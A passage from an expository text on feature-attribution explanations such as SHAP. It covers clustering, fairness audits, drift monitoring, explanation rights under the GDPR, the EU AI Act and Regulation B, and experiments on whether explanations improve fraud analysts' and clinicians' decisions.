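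Clustering raw data groups applicants who have similar finances, while clustering contributions groups applicants whose scores have similar explanations, so the two methods can produce very different groups. For the lender whose model scores applicants 60 if their debt ratio is 40 or more and 20 otherwise, debt ratios of 39 and 41 are close in the raw data but contribute −20 and +20. Debt ratios of 41 and 95 are far apart but both contribute +20.

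To demonstrate the method, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of 500 trees on census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They computed SHAP values for 2,000 people and repeatedly merged the most similar cases into larger groups. Distinct subgroups appeared, each with different features behind its predictions, so two people with the same predicted chance of a high income could end up in different groups.

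They also applied the method to Alzheimer's disease data, with the activity levels of 200 groups of genes as features and a cognitive test score as the outcome. To judge the clusters, they measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions remained when each prediction was replaced by its cluster's average. In both this data and the census data, as the clusters became fewer and larger, those based on SHAP values preserved more of the variation than those based on the older Saabas method.

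This test is limited evidence for using contributions instead of values, because it didn't include clusters of the raw gene data. Groups also score higher on it when their members have similar predictions. Patients with similar contributions always have similar predictions, since the contributions add up to the prediction, so the test doesn't show that the patients in a group have anything biological in common. A researcher looking for unknown subtypes of the disease should also cluster the raw gene data, because a subtype that doesn't affect the predicted cognitive score might not appear in the contributions.

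### Comparing groups of people

Auditors who check a model for discrimination usually compare its outcomes, such as the approval rates for men and women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out.

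Ferrara's remedy is to train a second model, called an inspector, to predict people's group from their feature contributions alone. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara takes this as proof that the first model treats the groups differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses the same test, which Ferrara and Mougan Navarro developed with other researchers.

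The loan formula shows why "proof" is too strong. Suppose half of the applicants belong to group A, with an average income of 50 and an average debt ratio of 30, and half to group B, with averages of 60 and 38. Both groups have an average score of 45. Compared with the whole pool, income contributes +2 on average for group A and −2 for group B, while the debt ratio contributes −2 for group A and +2 for group B. An inspector could use this pattern to guess people's groups, but the lender applies the same formula to everyone, and the contributions differ because the groups' incomes and debt ratios differ.

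Whether that counts as unequal treatment depends on one's view of fairness. An auditor might reasonably object to a formula that uses debt if debt is closely tied to ethnicity. The contributions can show her which features to ask about, but to judge whether the objection is justified, she would have to look at the feature values and ask whether the differences are relevant to repayment.

### Monitoring a model in use

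A lender may have to wait years to find out whether a new borrower defaults. Until then, it can't measure how accurate its model is for current applicants, but it can check whether they differ from the people in the training data. The usual method is to compare the distributions of feature values or predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the distributions of the contributions instead. An *explanation shift* is a difference between the contributions for training data and those for new data.

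This idea resembles an earlier one from debugging. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper also titled *Explanation Shift*, credit Lundberg and others with suggesting in 2020 that engineers monitor SHAP values to find bugs in the software that feeds a model. For example, if an update made the loan system send incomes in single units instead of thousands, an income of 40,000 would contribute −0.4 × (40,000 − 50) = −15,980. The raw income would reveal this bug just as clearly, so the case for using contributions depends on subtler changes.

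The example in both papers uses two features, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The features are independent in the original data but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, where their individual distributions are unchanged. A boosted decision tree model learns to predict the product of the two features. The researchers drew 50,000 cases from each data set and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples of a single quantity come from the same distribution.

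| Quantity compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| First feature's values | 0.33 |
| Second feature's values | 0.60 |
| First feature's contributions | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Second feature's contributions | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distribution hasn't changed. The tests on the feature values found nothing unusual, but the tests on the contributions found very strong evidence of a change.

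The reason is that each contribution contains both features. As in Kumar and colleagues' example of a model that multiplies its features, each feature gets an equal share of the product:

φ₁ = φ₂ = (x₁ × x₂) / 2

When the features are independent, their product averages 0. With a correlation of 0.2, high values tend to occur together, as do low values, and both combinations give a positive product. The average product rises to 0.2, and the average contribution rises to 0.1. An increase of 0.1 is small compared with the contributions' standard deviation of about 0.5, but with 50,000 cases in each sample, it is more than 30 times the sampling error. The contributions will be only roughly half the product, because the trees approximate it.

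The p-values make the method look better than it is. Each contribution is about half of the prediction, so a test on the predictions would have detected the same change. Calculating the correlation between the two raw features in each sample would also have detected it, with a sampling error of less than 0.005. Tests on one feature at a time can't detect a change in correlation, so a joint test of the raw features is a fairer comparison. In the 2023 paper's comparison of methods, joint tests on the raw data also detected this kind of shift.

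### Testing the contributions together

Mougan and colleagues also built a detector that looks at all the contributions at once. It works in four steps:

1. Compute contributions for a sample of the original data that the model didn't see in training.
2. Compute contributions for the new data.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a case's contributions which of the two samples it belongs to.
4. Measure how well the classifier does on cases that it has not seen.

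The measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random new case above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two samples. If the AUC is much higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed.

Mougan Navarro tested the detector on a model that predicts the product of two features plus a third feature. He gradually increased the correlation between the first two features and recorded how closely each monitoring method's signal followed that correlation. A result of 1 means the signal rose linearly with the correlation.

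| What the method monitors | How closely its signal followed the shift |
|---|---|
| Each raw feature separately | 0.01 |
| Raw features together, with a classifier | 0.18 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 |
| Predictions, with a distance measure | 0.97 |
| Contributions together, with a classifier | 0.99 |

The contributions detected the change barely better than the predictions, which require no explanation method. They did much better than the raw features, but that gap may come from the choice of classifier. The detector was a logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of its inputs. A change in correlation doesn't alter the average of any weighted sum of the raw features, so a logistic regression has almost nothing to learn from them. The contributions already include the product of the features, so the same classifier can detect the change. If the test on the raw features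 also used a logistic regression, a classifier that can handle interactions would probably have scored much higher than 0.18.

### Which changes each method can detect

Considering several kinds of change strengthens the argument for monitoring contributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed follow-up, describes two kinds in which another method goes wrong.

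Tests on feature values and tests on contributions can give different results when the distribution of an unused feature changes. Suppose a lender whose formula gives postcode no weight opens a branch in another city, so its applicants' postcodes change but their incomes and debts do not. A test on the raw data raises an alarm, although the predictions and the marginal contributions stay the same.

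In the other, a model adds two features. In the original data, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same, so a lender that monitors only predictions would miss the change. The contributions reveal it, because the first feature's average contribution rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1. Tests on the individual raw features would also reveal it.

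Unlike predictions or raw data, contributions give the desired result in both examples. However, a lender could get much of this advantage by monitoring its model's predictions along with the features the model uses.

The method has more difficulty with linear models. In the loan formula, the marginal contribution of income is −0.4 × (income − 50), which depends only on income. If low incomes and high debts start to occur together more often, but neither feature's own distribution changes, the distribution of each contribution also stays the same. Tests on individual contributions would therefore miss the change. The scores would spread out, because more applicants would have both problems or neither, so a test on the predictions could detect the change.

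Mougan and colleagues use a linear model to argue that contributions do reveal changes in correlation, but their argument depends on the conditional value function. Suppose a model has weights a and b, and its two features have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The conditional contribution of the first feature is

φ₁ = a·x₁ + ½ρ·(b·x₁ − a·x₂)

When ρ is 0, only the marginal contribution, a·x₁, remains. When ρ changes, the second term appears and the distribution of the contributions can change, but only if the analyst puts the new value of ρ into the formula. If she keeps the 0 from the training data, the contributions remain a·x₁. She can therefore detect the change this way only after measuring the correlation in the new data, and by then she already knows that it has changed.

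| What changes | Each raw feature | Raw features together | Predictions | Each marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, in a product model | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it | Detects it |
| An unused feature | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two features swap ranges, in a sum | Detects it | Detects it | Miss it | Detects it |
| Correlation, in a linear model | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it | Misses it |
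| The link between inputs and outcomes | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it |

The last row matters most to a lender. Suppose a recession makes people with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 60 default twice as often as before, while the mix of applicants stays the same. The model receives the same inputs, so it returns the same scores and contributions. The scores are now too low, but the lender can't detect this without data on loan outcomes.

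In one example from the 2022 paper, contributions did reveal a change of this kind, but only after the researchers trained a second model on the new outcomes and compared the two models. A lender with the new outcomes can check how often its original model was wrong without a second model, although the comparison might help it understand why. The 2022 paper also concluded that explanation shift could be a better indicator of declining accuracy, but the 2023 paper states that the method can't predict a loss of accuracy. An explanation shift is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than evidence that the model has become worse.

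### Results on survey data

In the 2023 paper, Mougan and colleagues trained models on US census survey data from California in 2014 and applied the detector to data from every state in 2018. For predicting whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, the 2018 data from California was closest to the original data and the data from Puerto Rico was furthest from it. Citizenship had the largest effect on the Puerto Rico result. For predicting employment, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico, so the contributions in most states looked much like those in California.

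These results are plausible, but they can't show that the detector is accurate because nobody knows the correct amount of explanation shift for a state. In the 2023 paper, Kansas is the furthest state when predicting income. Mougan Navarro's thesis has the same result, with the same leading features, for commuting time, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.

In another experiment in the thesis, Mougan Navarro trained models on US income data that excluded one ethnic group, then added members of that group to the new data in increasing proportions, so the size of the change was known. The models did not receive ethnicity as a feature. With a boosted tree model, the group's share had a correlation of 0.98 with the contribution-based signal and 0.99 with the simple test on individual raw features. The results for a logistic regression model were the same.

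On real data, the simpler method performed as well as the new one. Contributions may still help an analyst understand how the new group affects the model, which a test on raw data alone can't show. A sensible lender would first run simple tests on its raw data and predictions, compute contributions if those tests detect a change, and check the model against actual outcomes as soon as they are available.

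### Reasons owed to the people affected

Monitoring is optional for the lender, but the law may require the lender to give applicants explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two separate rights that correspond fairly closely to feature values and contributions.

Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. For the first applicant, this includes her income of 40 and her debt ratio of 60. A list of feature values satisfies this right, and she can then use Article 16 to demand that the lender correct any that are wrong. Contributions alone would not be enough, because she couldn't check her debt ratio if the lender told her only that it added 15 points.

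Article 15(1)(h) also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. The rule can also cover a company that only supplies a credit score. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

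The same court, the CJEU (2025), considered what the right to information requires in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports an earlier finding in the case that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information.

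The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested in its judgment that a company might instead tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

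A list of feature values would not satisfy this ruling, because it doesn't show how the company used them. Contributions would come closer. The first applicant could learn that, compared with the average applicant, her debt ratio raised her score by 15 points and her income raised it by 4. But she would also need to know that the lender rejects scores above 50, and contributions don't show how different data would have changed the result, which was the court's own example. The lender would have to run the model on changed data to tell her, for instance, that she would qualify with a debt ratio of 32. The court did not rule on SHAP or any other attribution method, so whether contributions plus such an example would be enough is a matter of judgement.

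A lender might object that the contributions would reveal its formula, as they can for a linear model, but it can't settle this question alone. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers the information a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

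Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them and rely on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

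Feature values again explain too little. Contributions could describe the main elements of a score, but not the system's role in the decision. Suppose a loan officer sees the applicant's score of 64, phones her employer and rejects her because her job is about to end. Her debt ratio still contributes +15 to the score, but the lender would mislead her if it gave that as the main reason for the rejection. To explain the system's role, the lender has to describe what the officer did with the score.

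Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. However, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Since the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear how much people can use it before then.

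In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons in the *adverse-action notice* or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score. Copying out her application form wouldn't be enough either, because a full list of feature values doesn't identify the principal reasons.

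Contributions can identify a lender's reasons for denying credit. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose these reasons from a scoring system, and for a simple points system, both amount to ranking contributions. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. The choice of reference can change the order of the reasons.

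Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 42, so his score is 50 − 12 + 21 = 59. The lender accepts scores of up to 50, and applicants who only just pass have an average income of 35 and an average debt ratio of 27.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt ratio | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +8 | +6 | Income |
| Applicants who only just passed | 49.5 | +2 | +7.5 | Debt ratio |

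The commentary also permits other methods that give substantially similar results. It does not address whether SHAP qualifies for a model with interactions, in which a factor has no fixed number of points.

The notice need not contain any numbers. According to the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore receive only the names of the features that the lender ranked highest, without her feature values or contributions. Those features are reasons for the refusal, but changing them may not lead to approval.

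The reasons must also relate to factors the lender scored. This requirement is a strong argument for marginal contributions, because conditional ones can give credit to a feature the model never received as input.

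## Whether people decide better with attributions than with the data alone

An adverse-action notice reaches the applicant after the lender has decided. A lender can also show the loan officer each feature's contribution before the decision, hoping she will make a better one.

Testing whether the contributions help officers decide takes three groups: one sees only the application form, one sees the form and the model's score, and one sees the form, the score and the contributions. Suppose the first group judges 65% of applicants correctly and the third judges 70% correctly. The score alone could explain the improvement, so the lender needs to compare the third group with the second. If the second group also judges 70% correctly, adding the contributions did not improve accuracy.

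Studies often leave out a comparison group that sees the predictions without explanations. In one study, Lundberg and others gave anaesthetists a system that predicted risks during surgery and explained them with SHAP. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) finds the evidence for the system as a whole compelling. But no anaesthetist saw the predictions alone, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

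### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on payment fraud that included all three kinds of information. An online retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review the payments whose scores fall in the uncertain middle band. Three professional analysts, all experienced with the system, approved or declined real past payments from this band. Half the sampled payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time.

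The analysts judged 200 payments from the data alone, then another 200 with the data and the model's score. They then judged 900 with the data, the score and an explanation, 300 each for LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for tree models). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods used the same layout, so the layout couldn't cause differences in results between them.

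| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

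The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score cut their time by a quarter but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, to barely better than chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest this happened because the payments were close to the model's decision threshold, where the score is least certain.

The evidence that the score did harm is weak. The p-value was 0.08, which is significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the more common 0.05. The analysts also worked through the three stages in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected their speed and accuracy.

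The effect of the explanations themselves is best judged against the data and score without them. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with an explanation, depending on the method, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the number of payments to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real benefit of 5 or 10. The explanations may have offset some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score. Even so, a retailer that cared only about accuracy would have no reason, based on these results, to show its analysts the score or the explanations.

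### The same task under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, ran it again with the same retailer's transactions and model. Their paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024 after the preprint, again relied on three analysts, but it changed much of the design:

- **Fraud rate.** They kept the real rate of 15% instead of raising it to 50%.
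- **Choices.** Analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work.
- **Costs.** The main measure was money lost, not the share of correct decisions.
- **Sample size.** Analysts judged 500 payments with each kind of information.
- **Placebos.** Some explanations listed random features, and others listed true but irrelevant facts, such as the last digit of the credit card.

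The new measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers based the dollar amounts on transaction data and conversations with the analysts. They valued a legitimate purchase of $100 at $400, because the customer will probably come back. They assumed that half of blocked customers pay another way and one in ten leaves for good, so blocking the purchase loses $80 of the $400 on average. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300.

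Accuracy gives these two mistakes equal weight. With 15% fraud, approving every payment would be about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed with any kind of information. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were equally large on average, approving every payment would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, and the analysts always lost less than that.

| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
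|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

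The score now raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) and saved 28 seconds per decision, but did not significantly change the amount of money lost. About 22 of the 28 seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because each escalation counts as ten extra minutes.

The apparent benefit of explanations disappeared, as none of the three methods significantly improved accuracy or dollar regret over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos, which included explanations made of random features, gave similar results to the real explanations, so the analysts can't have been getting much out of the contributions.

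Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more realistic design. That is plausible, especially for the change in fraud rate, because an analyst who is used to fraud being rare will approve most payments, which works well when 15% are fraudulent but badly when half are. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so they can't tell which mattered. The original finding about the score was also weak enough that chance may explain part of the difference.

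With 500 payments for each kind of information, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 5 points in accuracy, so explanations might still help or hurt by a few points despite their negative result. Order is again a problem, because SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last. They may have been slower with SHAP partly because they hadn't yet learned to ignore explanations.

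### Larger experiments with students and crowd workers

Professional analysts are scarce, so most researchers recruit people who are easier to find. Three such experiments from 2019 to 2021 had many more participants than the fraud studies, but the participants had far less expertise.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 102 students to check a model's predictions that certain people earned over $50,000 a year. The students saw five facts about each person, the model's confidence in its prediction and its average confidence. They judged each of ten cases first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. Their accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it.

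The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size, and ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. This is more informative than an ordinary failure to find a difference. SHAP didn't make the task feel easier either, as the students' average rating on a nine-point scale of mental effort was 4.7 without it and 4.8 with it. However, the students might have stuck to their first answers when they saw the same case again.

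A follow-up with 57 people avoided that problem by showing each case to some participants with SHAP and to others without it. Participants checked predictions, based on 13 features, about which pupils would pass mathematics. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect, but this time the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

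Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, assigned 300 crowd workers to see no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Half judged whether people had high incomes, and half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each worker judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The explanations came from anchor LIME, which produces rules listing facts that are enough to determine the prediction. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about feature contributions.

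For the income cases, adding an explanation to the prediction made no significant difference to how well workers did (p = 0.28). Workers with both did significantly better than workers with neither, but workers with the prediction alone also did better than those with neither. Without the prediction-only group, the experiment would have seemed to show that explanations work. For the reoffending cases, the three groups did about equally well.

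Only 14 of the 200 workers who saw predictions were more accurate than the model they were using, although people and models are supposed to do better together than either does alone. Ten of the 14 had seen the prediction without an explanation.

### Choosing between two models

The two experiments above and the fraud studies asked people about cases, whereas *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) asked them about models. This gave attributions a better chance of helping, because they can contain information about a model that the feature values and the prediction do not.

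Each of 796 crowd workers chose ten times which of two models would predict the prices of New York Airbnb listings more accurately. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The workers based their choices on bar charts, identical in style, of the features that mattered most to each model. Some workers saw SHAP values, some saw the weights of *ridge* or *lasso* regressions (two kinds of linear model), and some saw random numbers presented as an explanation. One version of the data used 19 numerical features, and the other, which the researchers call *sparse*, added eight more, mostly yes/no indicators.

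| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5% on the sparse data is the best result in the experiment. It is about 9 points above the placebo, in which people saw random numbers and chose correctly 60.2% of the time, and almost 20 points above chance. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people in the placebo group picked whichever model showed the smaller error for the listing shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten sparse examples. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlights also provided much of the benefit of real ones.

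The ridge regression did more than 13 points worse than random numbers on the sparse data, though it did best with 19 features. A real explanation can therefore lead people to the wrong model. The number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that attributions were of marginal use, which seems fair for the experiment as a whole but slightly understates the usefulness of SHAP, which beat the placebo in both versions.

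### Taking advice and being right

An explanation can affect a decision by making people trust the model more. The added trust improves their accuracy only when the model is right, so researchers need to measure trust and accuracy separately.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and then with its estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of training images, so the study did not test feature attributions, but its measures would work just as well for SHAP.

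One of them is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the model's answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates an age of 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she settles on 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.65, which was the average in the study before the clinicians saw explanations. If the true age is 205 days, moving toward the model's estimate has increased her error from 5 days to 8.

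The researchers therefore also counted *appropriate reliance*, which means that people use the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than their own and ignore it when it is further away.

| Measure | No model | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |
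| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' errors by about a third. Adding the explanation produced only one statistically significant change, a small rise in their confidence. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have made smaller errors by copying its estimates. They aren't trained to estimate the age by eye, which makes it more surprising that they didn't copy the model.

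Individual results varied widely around the averages. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to see their errors shrink, but nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the study could have missed even a fairly strong predictor.

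Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) described a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople who looked at images with AI advice. According to the article, adding explanations did more harm than good in some situations, perhaps because people find them too persuasive. Lenders should be wary of the same effect, because a loan officer who accepts more of the model's scores after seeing contributions may simply be accepting more of its mistakes.

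### Why people feel helped when they aren't

Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the fraud analysts after each decision how confident they were. With the score alone, the analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions. This rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although their decisions were no better. LIME, which gave them the most confidence, also had the highest dollar regret, though that difference could be due to chance. The analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were poor. They rated the information on the screen as much worse than when they had the data alone, even though the screen still showed all the same data and they decided about as well.

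Part of the reason may be that people don't use contributions much. When Weerts and colleagues had their students write about how they reached their answers, the students mostly cited the feature values, followed by the model's confidence. If a contribution fitted their expectations, they took it as a sign that the prediction was right, and if it didn't, they adjusted the model's confidence up or down. They rarely changed their minds because of SHAP. People can also skip explanations. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that explained shift allocations with SHAP. There, 82 of 156 nurses looked at the explanations regularly. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may be more willing to look, and nobody tested whether the nurses understood the explanations.

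People who read explanations may overestimate what they have learned. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how a complex thing works until somebody asks them to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it among people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers. The participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to its Shapley value. They rated how well they understood the model before and after a test of that understanding, and their ratings were lower after the test.

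A hard test might lower anyone's rating, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the explanations misled people. But Shapley values are easy to misread. Someone who sees fever contribute +30 for several patients could conclude that it always does, without noticing that they all had a cough as well, and then predict the next case wrongly. Chromik and colleagues point out that giving each feature a single number hides interactions like this.

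The form of an explanation also affects how people respond to it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for QCancer, a cancer risk calculator: SHAP and Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time. The participants, who were members of the public and medical students, said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. When the researchers took format into account, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart, so much of the apparent preference for Occlusion-1 was a preference for text.

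A sentence explaining the first loan applicant's score could read, "Her debt ratio of 60% raised her score by 15 points compared with the average applicant." This sentence gives the feature value, the direction and the reference, while a bar labelled "debt ratio" may leave out all three. The QCancer study measured how well people felt they understood, which Chromik and colleagues found to be unreliable, so it can't show that the sentence leads to better decisions than the bar.

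The same goes for interviews about which explanations people like. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine it with other types of explanation, such as counterfactuals. These preferences are useful for designing a screen. But in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change health workers' satisfaction, trust or reported understanding.

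### The best case for attributions

Contributions may help most when a model has a serious fault that experts have the knowledge to recognise, but none of these experiments gave experts such a model. Amarasinghe and colleagues recall a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma an unreasonably low risk of dying because it had no information about the more intensive care that hospitals routinely gave them. A doctor who sees a low score next to "asthma: yes" might assume that the asthma had raised the score. A negative contribution would show her that the asthma had lowered it, and she would know to override the score.

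An ordinary accuracy experiment would probably miss such a benefit. If one patient in 50 has asthma, explanations that let doctors correct the model's mistake for every one of them would raise overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and the larger of the two fraud studies could not reliably detect even a 4-point gain. The retailer's model was also in everyday use and had well-chosen features, so its explanations probably contained few absurd reasons for the analysts to catch. But a hospital would need to find the asthma fault only once. Having a developer look for it in the feature contributions for many patients before the model goes into use would be safer than relying on each doctor to spot it at the bedside.

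Some of the experimental evidence fits this account. In the follow-up by Weerts and colleagues, large SHAP values drew people's attention to facts they otherwise passed over. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of 29 people with it. The researchers searched the answers for large differences and found similar shifts in five of the 14 cases. They found no case where SHAP made people neglect a fact they would have used. Drawing attention to a neglected fact could prevent a mistake if the fact is important.

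Weerts and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations made people significantly better at predicting a model's output. Together with SHAP's result in the Airbnb experiment, this suggests that feature contributions can teach people something about a model. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anybody has to predict a model's output at work. They cite research by Buçinca and others in which success at predicting outputs didn't predict whether explanations would help with a real task.

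Less experienced people may benefit more from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations helped non-specialists in the task but did not significantly help specialists. Practice with feedback could matter too. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they regularly hear which payments they got wrong in their normal work, but never found out in the experiment. With that feedback, they might have learned when to act on a contribution. The crowd workers in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment did get feedback after every case and still gained nothing measurable from explanations, but 50 quick judgements give much less practice than months on the job.

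## Explanations that only restate the input

An explanation can look informative, and make people more confident, without containing any information about the model. One way to check for this is to imagine replacing the model with a very different one. If the explanation would stay the same, it only describes the input.

Suppose the lender replaces its loan formula with the model that scores people by postcode, which also gives the first applicant 64. It is still true that her income is 40,000, but no longer true that her income raised her score by 4 points compared with the average applicant, because income contributes nothing to the new score.

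Some sentences fail this test less obviously. "Her income is below the average applicant's" compares her with other applicants and would be true under any model. "High debt is a common sign of risk" is general knowledge about borrowers. A refusal notice that lists only "debt ratio" passes, even without numbers, because the postcode lender's notice would list the postcode instead.

An explanation can also be right to stay the same when the model changes. If the lender refits its formula and only the weight on income changes, postcode's contribution should stay at 0. The replacement model therefore has to differ from the original as much as possible, and is usually one with random weights.

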